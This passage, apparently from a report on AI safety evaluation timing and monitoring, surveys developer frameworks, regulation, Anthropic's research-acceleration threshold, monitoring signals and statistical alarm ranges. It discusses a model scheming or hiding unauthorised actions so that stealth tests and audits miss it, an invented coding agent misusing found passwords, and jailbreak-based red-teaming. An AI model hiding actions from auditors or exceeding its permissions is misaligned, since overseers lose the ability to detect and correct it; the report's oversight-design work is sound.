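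Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, is the least specific of the four about timing. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent and works out how a model might help someone cause them. It promises to repeat this exercise periodically but does not say how often.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A developer can show that it meets them by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined. The code's safety and security chapter has more detailed rules on timing than any of the other texts.

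Measure 1.2 of that chapter requires developers to run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. Developers choose these points and must justify them. They can define them by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access to the model, inference compute, or the model's tools and permissions. A signatory could therefore adopt a fixed schedule, a change trigger or both. Including inference compute is useful, given AISI's results with larger token budgets.

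A developer must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. It must repeat the assessment and update its Model Report, the document in which it justifies the model's risks to the EU's AI Office, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially undermined. The code's examples of such grounds are a change to the model, a change in how people use it, a serious incident or near miss, and new evidence that the original tests were misleading. If the cause is a deliberate change by the developer, the developer must finish the update before releasing the change.

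Developers must also follow a fixed schedule, updating the Model Reports for their most capable models on the market at least every six months. The code allows exceptions, for example when the model's capabilities, behaviour and tools have not changed since the last report, or when the developer will release a more capable model within a month. The first exception weakens the schedule as a safeguard, because developers must know that nothing has changed to use it, and scheduled evaluations are partly meant to find that out. Developers must also assess their whole safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to doubt it.

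The code comes close to requiring out-of-range triggers. It requires developers to monitor their models after release, partly to find out whether a Model Report needs an update, and to state in the report the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. A developer could specify there how many confirmed unauthorised actions in a week would start a new assessment. However, the code does not require a number, and the AI Office would find a general statement about "significant new misuse" much harder to check.

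### State laws in America

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. These companies must publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. Whenever they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, they must publish a transparency report that includes a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose, they must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models.

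SB 53 leaves most of the timing of evaluations to the companies. A framework must describe how its developer decides that a model has changed enough to require a new report, and what would prompt an update to the framework. The law does not set these criteria, but a large developer that violates its published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

That may not make every voluntary promise enforceable. Anthropic says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it deals with SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents. Those documents are therefore the place to check whether California could enforce the policy's interval of three to six months, or any other deadline, against Anthropic.

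New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow the California law closely, including its yearly review of the framework. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. In an audit, an outsider checks the developer on a fixed date but does not necessarily evaluate the model again. If the auditor checks only whether the company followed its own procedures, the company could pass even if its tests no longer reflect its current system.

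### How the rules compare

| Rule | What calls for a new assessment or review | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Fourfold growth in effective compute, and every three months | Change trigger and fixed schedule |
| Anthropic, 2024 to early 2026 | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or six months of post-training improvements | Change trigger, partly measured in months |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Risk Report every three to six months; extra analysis for a significantly more capable or riskier model | Fixed schedule and change trigger |
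| OpenAI, April 2025 | New or updated deployment that might reach a capability threshold | Change trigger |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | First public release; later version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | Change trigger |
| Meta, February 2025 | Periodic study of threats, with no stated period | Loose schedule |
| EU code of practice | Trigger points chosen by the developer; justification materially undermined; Model Report every six months, with exceptions | Mixture |
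| California, SB 53 | New or substantially modified model; internal-use summaries every three months or on another agreed schedule; yearly framework review | Fixed schedule and change trigger |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Duties close to California's, including a yearly framework review | Fixed schedule and change trigger |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2028) | Annual audit | Fixed schedule |

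The three developers that originally used a compute threshold to trigger new evaluations have all dropped it. This may be partly because compute tracks capability less well than it did, now that developers can also improve a model by training it further or letting it work longer on each task. Their newer triggers, which are based on significant changes, can cover those improvements, but someone at the company has to recognise that a change is significant.

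None of the four developers' frameworks, nor the EU code or SB 53, requires a new evaluation when data from a system in use fall outside a set numerical range. Developers may have such ranges in internal procedures, and they do collect suitable data. Anthropic's August Risk Report, for example, has a long appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models. But the company's published policy does not specify a value of those data that would require a reassessment.

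### A number that Anthropic fixed in advance

Anthropic's policy contains one numerical threshold that resembles an out-of-range trigger. It concerns the automation of AI research, which could make capabilities improve so quickly that other dangers arrive before anyone has prepared for them. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which capabilities improve, but only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

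Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. The policy gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year:

effective compute after one normal year = 3 × 3 = 9 times the starting level

effective compute after one year at double the rate = 9 × 9 = 81 times the starting level

Anthropic compares new data with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Like CCSBT, it described its baseline beforehand.

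Anthropic's August 2026 report put the acceleration below the twofold threshold. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that progress had sped up considerably, mostly because of AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores had been growing since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval includes the threshold, so the estimate does not show whether Anthropic had crossed it.

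METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also looks back at the August report. It agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) adds that, by METR's calculation, the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

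Anthropic announced its decision in a filing for its planned stock market listing. On 26 October, it warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". According to the 9 November document accompanying its newest released model, that model did not meet the threshold, although this assessment was uncertain.

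The policy counts expected progress, which lets Anthropic act before slow-moving benchmarks confirm the trend but also makes the decision hard to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models, to avoid helping other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify and promised a further report on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

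Anthropic had also revised the threshold twice since February. In April it clarified that it meant double the progress in AI capabilities, not double the productivity of its researchers. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company said it wanted to capture runaway self-improvement, which it had found difficult to define. That purpose is reasonable, but the July change removed one way of meeting the threshold only a week before the date that the August report covered. A number fixed in advance is much weaker evidence if the company can redefine it as the data approach.

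This threshold comes closest to being a counterexample, but it is not fully an out-of-range trigger because it tracks progress from one model to the next. It could not reveal that a particular system in use had begun to behave differently. Meeting the threshold mainly leads to stronger protections, including comprehensive logs of AI development and more ambitious work on security.

Crossing the research threshold can also require an outside review. Anthropic must obtain one when a Risk Report has significant redactions and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. The November filing left unclear whether this requirement applies when Anthropic expects future models to cross the threshold but does not think its newest released model has. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. The next scheduled Risk Report is due by February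 2027.

On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Anthropic's policy requires a delay at the research threshold only in certain situations that depend on competitors, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Under the policy, the company may also pause in other circumstances.

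### Banks and their models

American banks have used something closer to an out-of-range trigger. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance (SR 11-7) on the models that banks use to value assets, predict losses and make other decisions. It called for banks to review each model at least once a year and validate it again after material changes. It also described back-testing, in which a bank compares a model's forecasts with what later happens.

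Back-testing generally uses an expected range or a confidence interval around each forecast. Suppose a model predicts that between 2% and 3% of a group of loans will default in the next year, and 5% do. SR 11-7 directed the bank to analyse the discrepancy and look for its cause if it was large or happened often. The guidance combined a fixed schedule, a change trigger and an out-of-range trigger for the same model.

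US regulators replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026, and the new guidance reportedly excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank that uses a language model to answer customers may therefore have no equivalent guidance for that model. The method in SR 11-7 would also be hard to apply directly, because a safety evaluation, unlike a loan model, does not usually predict a quantity that anyone later observes.

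## How to choose what to monitor

A safety case depends on assumptions about the system, its users and the people overseeing it. Many of these assumptions would have visible consequences if they were false, so a developer can choose what to monitor by working out what those consequences would be.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes these as a way to connect a safety case with data from the vehicle in operation. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold that bears on a claim in the safety case. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim is false and someone has to revise the argument. A camera's 1% rate of missed objects is not an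 indicator, because whether 1% is good enough depends on the vehicle's other sensors and where it drives.

AI safety cases rarely link their claims to monitoring in operation and to decisions about what to do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) examined 112 studies and found that at most 10% made this link.

A standard list of warning signs may not be an adequate substitute for a safety case. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) describes decades of work on such lists, mostly in the petrochemical industry, with entries such as maintenance backlogs, small leaks and surveys of staff attitudes. This work made little progress, and Leveson suggests that effective general indicators may not exist. She proposes deriving indicators from the assumptions behind each system's safety instead.

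### From claims to signals

In this invented example, a company sells a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on customers' machines. An unauthorised action is anything the agent does outside the permissions for its task, such as using a password it found. Every week the company audits 20,000 sessions chosen at random. Software flags suspicious actions, and people decide whether each one was unauthorised. In a two-week pilot they confirmed 12 unauthorised actions in 40,000 audited sessions, so the company expects about 6 a week, or 3 per 10,000 sessions.

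The company's safety case claims that the agent rarely exceeds its permissions and that people catch serious mistakes before they do damage. The company can get from these claims to monitoring signals in four steps:

1. List the claims in the safety case.
2. Under each claim, write down the assumptions it needs.
3. For each assumption, ask what someone would observe if it were false.
4. Keep the observations that the company can measure often enough to act on, and mark every assumption that has none.

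| Assumption | What would happen if it were false | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeds its permissions about as often as in the pilot | Auditors would find more cases | Confirmed unauthorised actions per 20,000 audited sessions |
| Auditors recognise most unauthorised actions | They would miss known examples planted among the sessions | Share of planted examples they find |
| Customers' programmers check the agent's code | They would approve long changes within seconds | Review time per 100 lines |
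| Customers use the agent for the same kinds of work as in the pilot | The mix of tasks and permissions would change | Share of sessions with access to live systems |
| The agent could not hide an unauthorised action if it tried | Audits might look normal | None |

In the fourth step, "often enough" depends on how quickly harm could follow. A monthly figure for review time would be adequate if programmers become careless gradually, but useless against an agent that could delete a customer's database within hours.

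Only scheduled tests can cover the assumption in the last row. The company could instruct a copy of the agent to hide an unauthorised action and see whether the auditors find it. If the most important assumptions in a safety case have no monitoring signal, its developer should put more effort into scheduled tests than into alarms.

People easily overlook assumptions about safeguards that already exist. Slides from the Flight Safety Foundation (2018), which draw on Leveson's work, therefore include a step for identifying existing controls and the assumptions behind them. In the coding example, human review is such a control. Someone writing a safety case could mention it in one sentence and never check whether anyone still does it carefully.

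### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm through scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human and at least a basic awareness of its own situation. It tested the model on proxy tasks for these abilities and concluded that the model fell short of what it would need.

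Six outside reviewers from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London then examined the case. Each spent about one day a week on it for three months and had little contact with DeepMind. They published their findings in April 2026 as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026).

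DeepMind said that its conclusion should also hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. The model was safe because it lacked certain abilities, and DeepMind would spend those months trying to build them, so the reviewers wanted a justification for the period. These abilities overlap with ones that make a model useful. A model that understands its situation can do more useful work on its own. Stealth draws on planning and creativity, and deception requires a sense of what other people know and believe, which also makes a better chat assistant.

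A fixed date for repeating evaluations is not enough, because nobody knows in advance when a model will acquire an ability. The reviewers therefore asked for an additional argument explaining what observed behaviour would invalidate the safety case. They also wanted DeepMind to specify which events would require a reassessment, how it would use anomalies and near misses to update its risk estimate, and which model versions, uses and capability levels the case covered.

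One of the reviewers' objections shows why some assumptions need to be marked as unobservable. A model that becomes stealthy enough will defeat the tests meant to detect stealth, so good results could continue after the tests have stopped working. The reviewers found no plan for noticing when this had happened.

Other assumptions in DeepMind's case would be easier to monitor. One was that people would oversee AI systems at least as well as they oversee human employees. The reviewers doubted this would last, since AI systems can produce more work than people can check, and people who come to trust a system check it less. DeepMind could measure how much AI-written code a person has read, and how often code reviewers catch faults planted in it.

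The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or written it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard of a release decision. They also praised DeepMind for publishing it and said its shortcomings were typical of the field.

### Recording how an argument could fail

Safety engineers call anything that weakens or invalidates a claim in a safety case a *defeater*. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, for which one defeater is unexpected turbulence at higher altitude. Looking for defeaters helps with the second step of the procedure, because it is often easier to attack an argument than to list all its assumptions. DeepMind's reviewers compiled a list of defeaters, one of which was that a model doesn't need to work out its own situation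 if the prompt already describes it.

A defeater card is a form for recording one defeater under the questions what, why, who, when, where and how. The "when" part has three entries: the event that activates the defeater, such as a software update; whether the defeater occurs once, periodically, continuously or in response to events; and the stage of the system's life when it matters. The "how" part covers monitoring, the risk that remains and ways to reduce the problem. Gohar and colleagues also recommend recording what should prompt people to re-examine an unresolved defeater.

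One completed card covers a drone that detects obstacles by combining radio signals, radar and cameras. The safety argument assumed that using several kinds of sensor would make detection more reliable. But in glare near the horizon or under partial cloud, the sensors can disagree, and the drone then switches between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. This happened in 15 of 100 test missions.

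Based on the card, one signal to monitor is the share of flights in glare or partial cloud, which changes before any near collision. The confidence score that the drone calculates for its own detections is unsuitable because it becomes unreliable in these conditions.

The coding company could write a card for the possibility that its agent finds working passwords in customers' files. Under "when", it might note that this becomes more likely as customers connect older projects. It could then monitor the share of sessions in which the agent can read a stored password, and that figure might rise weeks before the agent misuses one.

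Gohar and colleagues based the form on 46 papers and present two detailed examples, but they have not yet studied how other people use it. They warn about "defeater hacking", in which a team fills in cards for minor problems and leaves out the serious ones. The form can't help with a problem nobody has thought of, so a developer also needs some broad signals that many different failures would affect, such as the audit count.

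### Comparing kinds of signal

No single kind of signal is early, accurate and complete. The table compares six kinds that an AI developer could collect. The denominator is the number the developer should divide a count by before comparing weeks.

| Signal | How early it moves | How it goes wrong | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Late, after harm or a breach | Few false reports after investigation, but many cases go unreported | Sessions in the same period |
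| Near misses | Before harm | More reports may only mean that people are reporting better | Sessions in which the mistake was possible |
| Classifier flags | Within minutes | Mostly false when the behaviour is rare | Sessions screened |
| Audited samples | Within one audit cycle | Few false findings, but auditors miss what they cannot recognise | Sessions audited |
| User mix | Often before harm | The count is accurate, but the change may be harmless | All sessions |
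| Capability trends | Possibly months ahead | Test results may not carry over to real use | Test tasks attempted |

A count of incidents can rise simply because usage has grown, so it needs to be compared with the number of sessions checked. Eleven confirmed unauthorised actions would match the pilot's rate if they came from 37,000 sessions, but would be nearly twice that rate if they came from 20,000. The coding company avoids this problem by auditing the same number of sessions every week, however many its customers run.

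Leveson points out that incident reports can reveal only the kinds of events that have already happened. Incidents can still be strong evidence against a claim that something is extremely rare. She cites the lithium-ion batteries on the Boeing 787, which were assumed to fail once in 10 million flight hours. At that rate, about 0.005 failures would be expected in the first 52,000 hours, but there were two. However, 52,000 hours without a failure would have been almost no evidence for the assumed rate.

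One incident need not disprove a claim that already allows for a few. The 2021 article on UL 4600 indicators uses the example of a limit of one incident per 100 million kilometres. After the first incident, the manufacturer has to check the whole fleet's records to see whether that incident was the one allowed by the limit or part of a trend.

Classifier flags, by contrast, arrive quickly and in large numbers, but most may be false. Suppose that 6 of the coding company's 20,000 audited sessions contain an unauthorised action, and that the software flags all 6 and also 1% of the harmless sessions. That makes about 206 flags, 200 of them false. If unauthorised actions double to 12, the total rises only to about 212, which nobody would notice, but the number of confirmed flags doubles. Paying people to check the flags is therefore worthwhile, even though it makes the signal slower.

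Near misses include blocked actions and times a person had to step in. For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists frequent safety-filter activation, repeated replanning and more frequent human intervention as signs that safety margins are shrinking, even if nothing has failed yet. Interventions are harder to interpret for coding agents, since experienced users of Anthropic's agent interrupted it more often even as they gave it more freedom. A higher interruption rate could mean that the agent is making more mistakes or that its users have become better at noticing them.

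Changes in the user mix can show that an evaluation covered the wrong situations. OpenAI could have tracked the share of ChatGPT conversations in which people asked for personal advice, and a rise would have been a reason to test for sycophancy before complaints arrived. Engineers can monitor inputs in the same way. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes SMIRK, an automotive system whose developers combined a safety case with a monitor for inputs outside the range the system was designed to handle.

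Capability trends give the longest warning, as in METR's forecast for OpenAI's models, but they are mostly about future systems. They are more useful to the coding company for deciding which tests to prepare than for judging whether this week's sessions were safe.

A developer can also lose a useful warning by making a signal less sensitive. Before the 1984 toxic gas release at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, managers turned off the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool and raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match, which removed the early warning. An AI company could make the same mistake if it reduces its classifier's sensitivity because staff are tired of false flags. It should record each change and run the old and new versions together for a while, so that it can tell whether a fall in flags reflects less bad behaviour or only the lower sensitivity.

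Biases also affect which signals people choose to monitor. Leveson notes that people judge a danger more likely when examples come easily to mind, and that they find sudden, dramatic causes easier to imagine than slow, cumulative ones. After the Hugging Face break-in, AI developers are unlikely to overlook escapes from test environments, but they may pay less attention to a gradual decline in how carefully people read AI-written code.

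### Red-teaming as a signal

Ordinary use reveals little about whether attackers can get past a model's safeguards, since successful attackers have no reason to report it. A developer can gather evidence by paying people to attack the system for as long as it is in use, a practice called red-teaming. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) centres its safety case for a hypothetical AI assistant on this practice.

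Without safeguards, the assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Red-teamers receive a set of harmful requests, and the developer measures how long they need to get useful answers. They continue after release, searching the internet for new jailbreaks and buying them on black markets. The developer then uses a model to convert these times into an estimate of risk:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × damage per success × average probability of success

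The average accounts for how long different people are willing to keep trying. Safeguards reduce it by using up their time. Suppose a novice with an unprotected assistant would have a 10% chance of succeeding after 30 days, and the red team's results imply that getting the same answers past the safeguards takes another 40 days. The novice now needs 70 days to reach 10%, and many novices would give up before then. If the red team finds a jailbreak that cuts the extra time to 5 days, the novice needs only 35 days, and the estimated harm rises.

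The developer estimates the risk that the assistant adds by subtracting the harm it would expect without the assistant from the harm it expects with it. This added risk must stay below a threshold, T. If the estimate is heading above T, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a method that works on any request. The risk took three months to exceed T, because novices still needed time to carry out their plans. This result depends on the researchers' example values, and they call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also say the approach would probably not work where attackers could cause harm within days. Very cautious estimates could cause repeated false alarms.

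T, unlike a plausible range, marks the most risk the developer will accept. Suppose T is 100 and the estimate has stayed near 10 for months. If the estimate jumped to 60, the risk would still be acceptable, but the jump would show that the developer had misunderstood something about its safeguards or its attackers. A developer that checks only whether the estimate has passed T would miss this.

The company should also record the hours and skill that went into each risk estimate from red-teaming. If it halves the red-teaming budget or loses its best attackers, the team will find fewer jailbreaks and the estimated risk may fall, even though the system is no safer.

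Aviation engineers are also working to connect measurement to risk. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) derive safety indicators from the risk model in the safety case for aircraft that taxi autonomously, then use the measurements to revise the risk assessment.

### What to write down for each signal

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends specifying five things for every monitored condition: the assumption behind it, the signal and how often it is updated, the rule for deciding when the assumption no longer holds, the required response and its deadline, and who has authority to confirm or resolve the event.

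For the coding agent, the assumption is that it exceeds its permissions about as often as it did in the pilot. The signal is the number of confirmed unauthorised actions in 20,000 randomly chosen sessions, updated weekly, and the expected number is about 6. The rule will be a plausible range around that number, which the company has to calculate before launch. The company should also write down its definition of an unauthorised action, because a stricter definition could raise the count even if the agent's behaviour didn't change. The person who confirms an alarm should not have a bonus that depends on the product staying on sale.

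The deadline needs particular care when an agent produces code. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial safety case for a fictional robotics company that wants to use a coding agent. Some of DeepMind's reviewers took part in the trial. The paper discusses the delay between detecting a problem and responding to it, the possibility that the agent becomes more capable during the period the safety case covers, and the code already in the company's shipped products. Turning off the agent would not remove that code from the robots.

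## How to set a plausible range

The coding company expects to find about 6 unauthorised actions in its weekly audit of 20,000 sessions, because it found 12 in a two-week pilot. Counts vary by chance, so finding 8 in a week would hardly show that the agent had changed, but finding 30 would. Before launch, the company has to decide what count between 8 and 30 should trigger the alarm.

Statisticians use several kinds of interval that look alike on a chart but describe different things. A company that picks the wrong kind can set an alarm that goes off most weeks.

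### Four kinds of interval

A confidence interval estimates a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the agent's long-run rate of unauthorised actions. A prediction interval is the range in which the next observation should fall. A tolerance interval should contain at least a chosen share of all future observations, with a chosen level of confidence. Control limits, which factories use, are the bounds of ordinary variation around a known average, usually set three standard deviations above and below it.

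For measurements that follow a bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation s from n past observations, the formulas are:

confidence interval = m ± t × s / √n

prediction interval = m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

tolerance interval = m ± k × s

control limits = m ± 3 × s

The multiplier t comes from a standard table and is slightly above 2 for 95% confidence and a moderate number of observations. The multiplier k depends on n, the share to be covered and the confidence level.

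*Coverage Intervals* (Stoudt, Pintar and Possolo, 2021) uses 16 measurements of the percentage of iron in a powdered ore. The mean is 67.10 and the standard deviation is 0.47, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 66.85 to 67.35. Nine of the 16 measurements fall outside it. The interval is still correct because it estimates the average iron content, not the spread of single measurements. The formula for predicting a single measurement gives a range from 66.07 to 68.13, which excludes only one of the 16.

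With more data, a confidence interval shrinks towards a single value, but a prediction interval stays at about two standard deviations on either side of the average, because the next observation will still vary however well we know the average.

The trigger needs a prediction interval because it compares a new observation with what the assumptions allow. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* also prefers prediction intervals, because case numbers were low and noisy and health officials needed to know what extreme values they might see. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Unified Guidance* (2009), which covers monitoring at sites regulated under the federal hazardous-waste law, also emphasises prediction limits.

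Suppose the coding company instead used a confidence interval as its plausible range. From 12 actions in two weeks, the 95% interval for the weekly rate is 3.1 to 10.5. If the true rate were exactly 6, about 19% of weekly counts would fall outside that interval and set off the alarm. A longer pilot would cause more false alarms because it would narrow the interval. After 600 actions in 100 weeks, the interval would be about 5.5 to 6.5, so any weekly count other than 6 would set off the alarm.

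A tolerance interval is a reasonable alternative when a company will use one range for a long time. A prediction interval's 95% coverage is an average over all the pilots the company might have run. If the results of its pilot varied unusually little, the range will be too narrow every week until someone recalculates it. A tolerance interval protects against this by being wider, especially when data are scarce. *Normal Tolerance Interval Procedures in the tolerance Package* (Young, 2017) gives multipliers for an upper limit that covers 95% of observations with 95% confidence: 2.91 for ten observations and 2.40 for twenty. The extra width also makes real changes harder to detect.

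### The range for the coding agent

The bell-curve formulas fit small counts poorly, because counts must be whole numbers and cannot be negative. Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015) gives control limits of λ ± 3√λ for a count with average λ. For an average of 6, the limits are −1.3 and 13.3, so even a count of zero would not set off an alarm. *Inference and prediction for stochastic models of biological populations* describes a similar problem with cell counts, where bell-curve intervals included negative values.

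The Poisson distribution is the usual starting point for counts of separate events that occur at a steady rate. If the company's true rate is exactly 6 a week:

probability of y actions = e⁻⁶ × 6^y / y!

To get the central 95% range, the company adds up these probabilities, starting from a count of zero. The range starts at the count where the running total first reaches 2.5% and ends where it first reaches 97.5%, which gives 2 to 11.

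But the company does not know that the rate is exactly 6 actions a week, because twelve actions in two weeks could easily have come from a rate of 5 or 8. A Gamma distribution, which spreads probability over positive numbers, can describe this uncertainty. Its shape parameter is 12, the number of actions found in the pilot, and its rate parameter is 2, the number of weeks observed. A company with relevant earlier data could add those actions to the shape parameter and those weeks to the rate parameter.

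Averaging the Poisson probabilities over all the rates that the Gamma distribution allows produces a negative binomial distribution. *A Bayesian Measure of Model Accuracy* gives the general formula, which for this pilot becomes:

probability of y actions = (11 + y)! / (11! × y!) × (2/3)¹² × (1/3)^y

| | Rate exactly 6 | Rate estimated from the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 6 |
| Variance | 6 | 9 |
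| Central 95% range | 2 to 11 | 1 to 13 |
| Probability of 12 or more | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Probability of zero | 0.2% | 0.8% |

The variance of 9 consists of 6 for chance variation from week to week and 3 for uncertainty about the rate. The company should use a plausible range of 1 to 13. If it treated the pilot's average as the true rate, it would calculate a 2.0% probability of a count of 12 or more, but the probability given the pilot data is 4.8%.

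A longer pilot would narrow the range only slightly, because most of the variation is chance. Twenty-four actions in four weeks would give a range of 1 to 12 instead of 1 to 13. Both ranges cover slightly more than 95% because counts are whole numbers. The range of 1 to 13 covers 97.6%.

### Three ways to calculate a range

The negative binomial range comes from a *fitted statistical model*. This method takes little effort and can work with two weeks of data, but the range depends on the model's form. The version above assumes that the rate stays constant, that unauthorised actions occur independently, and that one week's count has no bearing on the next.

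The last assumption fails if problems persist. A faulty setting at a large customer might produce extra unauthorised actions for a month until someone corrects it, so several high weeks would occur in a row. If the correlation between neighbouring weeks is 0.5 and halves with each additional week between them, 52 weeks of data would estimate the average only about as precisely as 17 independent weeks.

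*Simulation from a set of plausible models* is the method behind CCSBT's and NAFO's ranges, which therefore include uncertainty about how the fishery works as well as chance. The coding company could do the same in four steps:

1. Choose several models of how unauthorised actions arise and how auditors find them, and give each model a weight.
2. Pick a model at random according to the weights, and pick values for its uncertain quantities.
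3. Simulate each week's sessions, actions and audit results, including any problems that last for several weeks.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the central 95% of the simulated counts for each week.

Suppose the company is unsure whether its later customers will resemble those in the pilot. It expects 4 unauthorised actions a week if they give the agent less access than the pilot customers did, 6 if they give it the same access, and 9 if they give it more. If the company weights these three possibilities equally and uses a Poisson distribution for each, the central 95% range is 1 to 14 actions a week.

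This method can handle almost any kind of dependence over time, but only if one of the models includes it. It also assumes that at least one of the models is close to the truth. The company should leave out any model in which the safety case fails. For example, if 9 unauthorised actions a week would be too many, including a model that predicts 9 would widen the range to cover the situation the alarm is supposed to detect.

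Scientists can also check whether a whole set of models has failed. The US Geological Survey (USGS) describes such a method and its application to northern pintail ducks. In 1985, the method would have detected a change in where the ducks breed, 20 years before managers found the change and allowed for it in hunting regulations. The researchers already knew about the change when they did this analysis, so the result is weaker evidence than a warning given at the time.

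*Conformal prediction* takes the range from past forecasting errors instead of assuming a particular distribution. Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, describe the basic version. A company fits a forecasting model on some of its data, then records the size of the model's errors on n further observations. It sorts those errors from smallest to largest and takes the one in this position, rounded up:

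position = 0.95 × (n + 1)

The 95% range is the forecast plus or minus that error. With 39 weeks of errors, for example, the company would use the 38th smallest. A 95% range requires at least 19 weeks of errors, so a two-week pilot is far too short.

This range is guaranteed to contain the next observation at least 95% of the time only if the observations are *exchangeable*, meaning that they would be equally probable in any order. *Conformal prediction for time series* (2020) calls this assumption "hardly reasonable" for data collected over time. Stocker and colleagues find that mild dependence does little harm if the process stays stable, but a change in the process is much more serious.

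In a test on simulated data with a 90% range, the share of observations inside the range fell from about 90% to 84% when the average rose permanently by one standard deviation. The extra misses are a failure in forecasting, but someone designing a trigger can use them as a signal that the average has changed. The signal is faint, because misses rise only from about 10 to 16 in every 100 observations.

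Adaptive conformal methods restore the coverage by changing the range as new data arrive. One of them widens the range after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success. It does this by updating the share of misses, a, that the next range should allow:

new a = old a + γ × (target share of misses − 1 if the last observation missed, or 0 if it did not)

With a target of 10% and a step size γ of 0.01, a miss lowers a from 10% to 9.1%, and a success raises it from 10% to 10.1%. In the long run, the share of misses approaches the target however the data change. In Stocker and colleagues' simulation, this method brought coverage back to about 90% after the shift.

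A model that predicts next week's count mainly from last week's is a bad choice for an out-of-range trigger. If the agent began to exceed its permissions twice as often, the model's range would widen until it included the new counts. The company can use such models to plan its auditors' workload, but the trigger should compare each count with a range fixed at the last evaluation.

A fixed range has to cover many weeks ahead, which is harder to guarantee. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) notes that existing conformal methods for forecasting several steps ahead seldom have guarantees unless the data are exchangeable. A range's past record is also difficult to check when observations depend on one another. *Conformal Coverage for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) shows that dependence changes how much the observed coverage varies by chance, and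 that very strong dependence can make the usual bell-curve approximation wrong. If the company expected two misses in 40 weeks and saw four, that might therefore be weaker evidence of a problem with the range than it appears.

For a new product, a fitted model is usually the only practical option. Simulation is worth the extra work when the company has several credible explanations of how the signal arises. Conformal ranges become useful later for checking whether the fitted model's errors are as small as assumed.

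### Clusters and changing traffic

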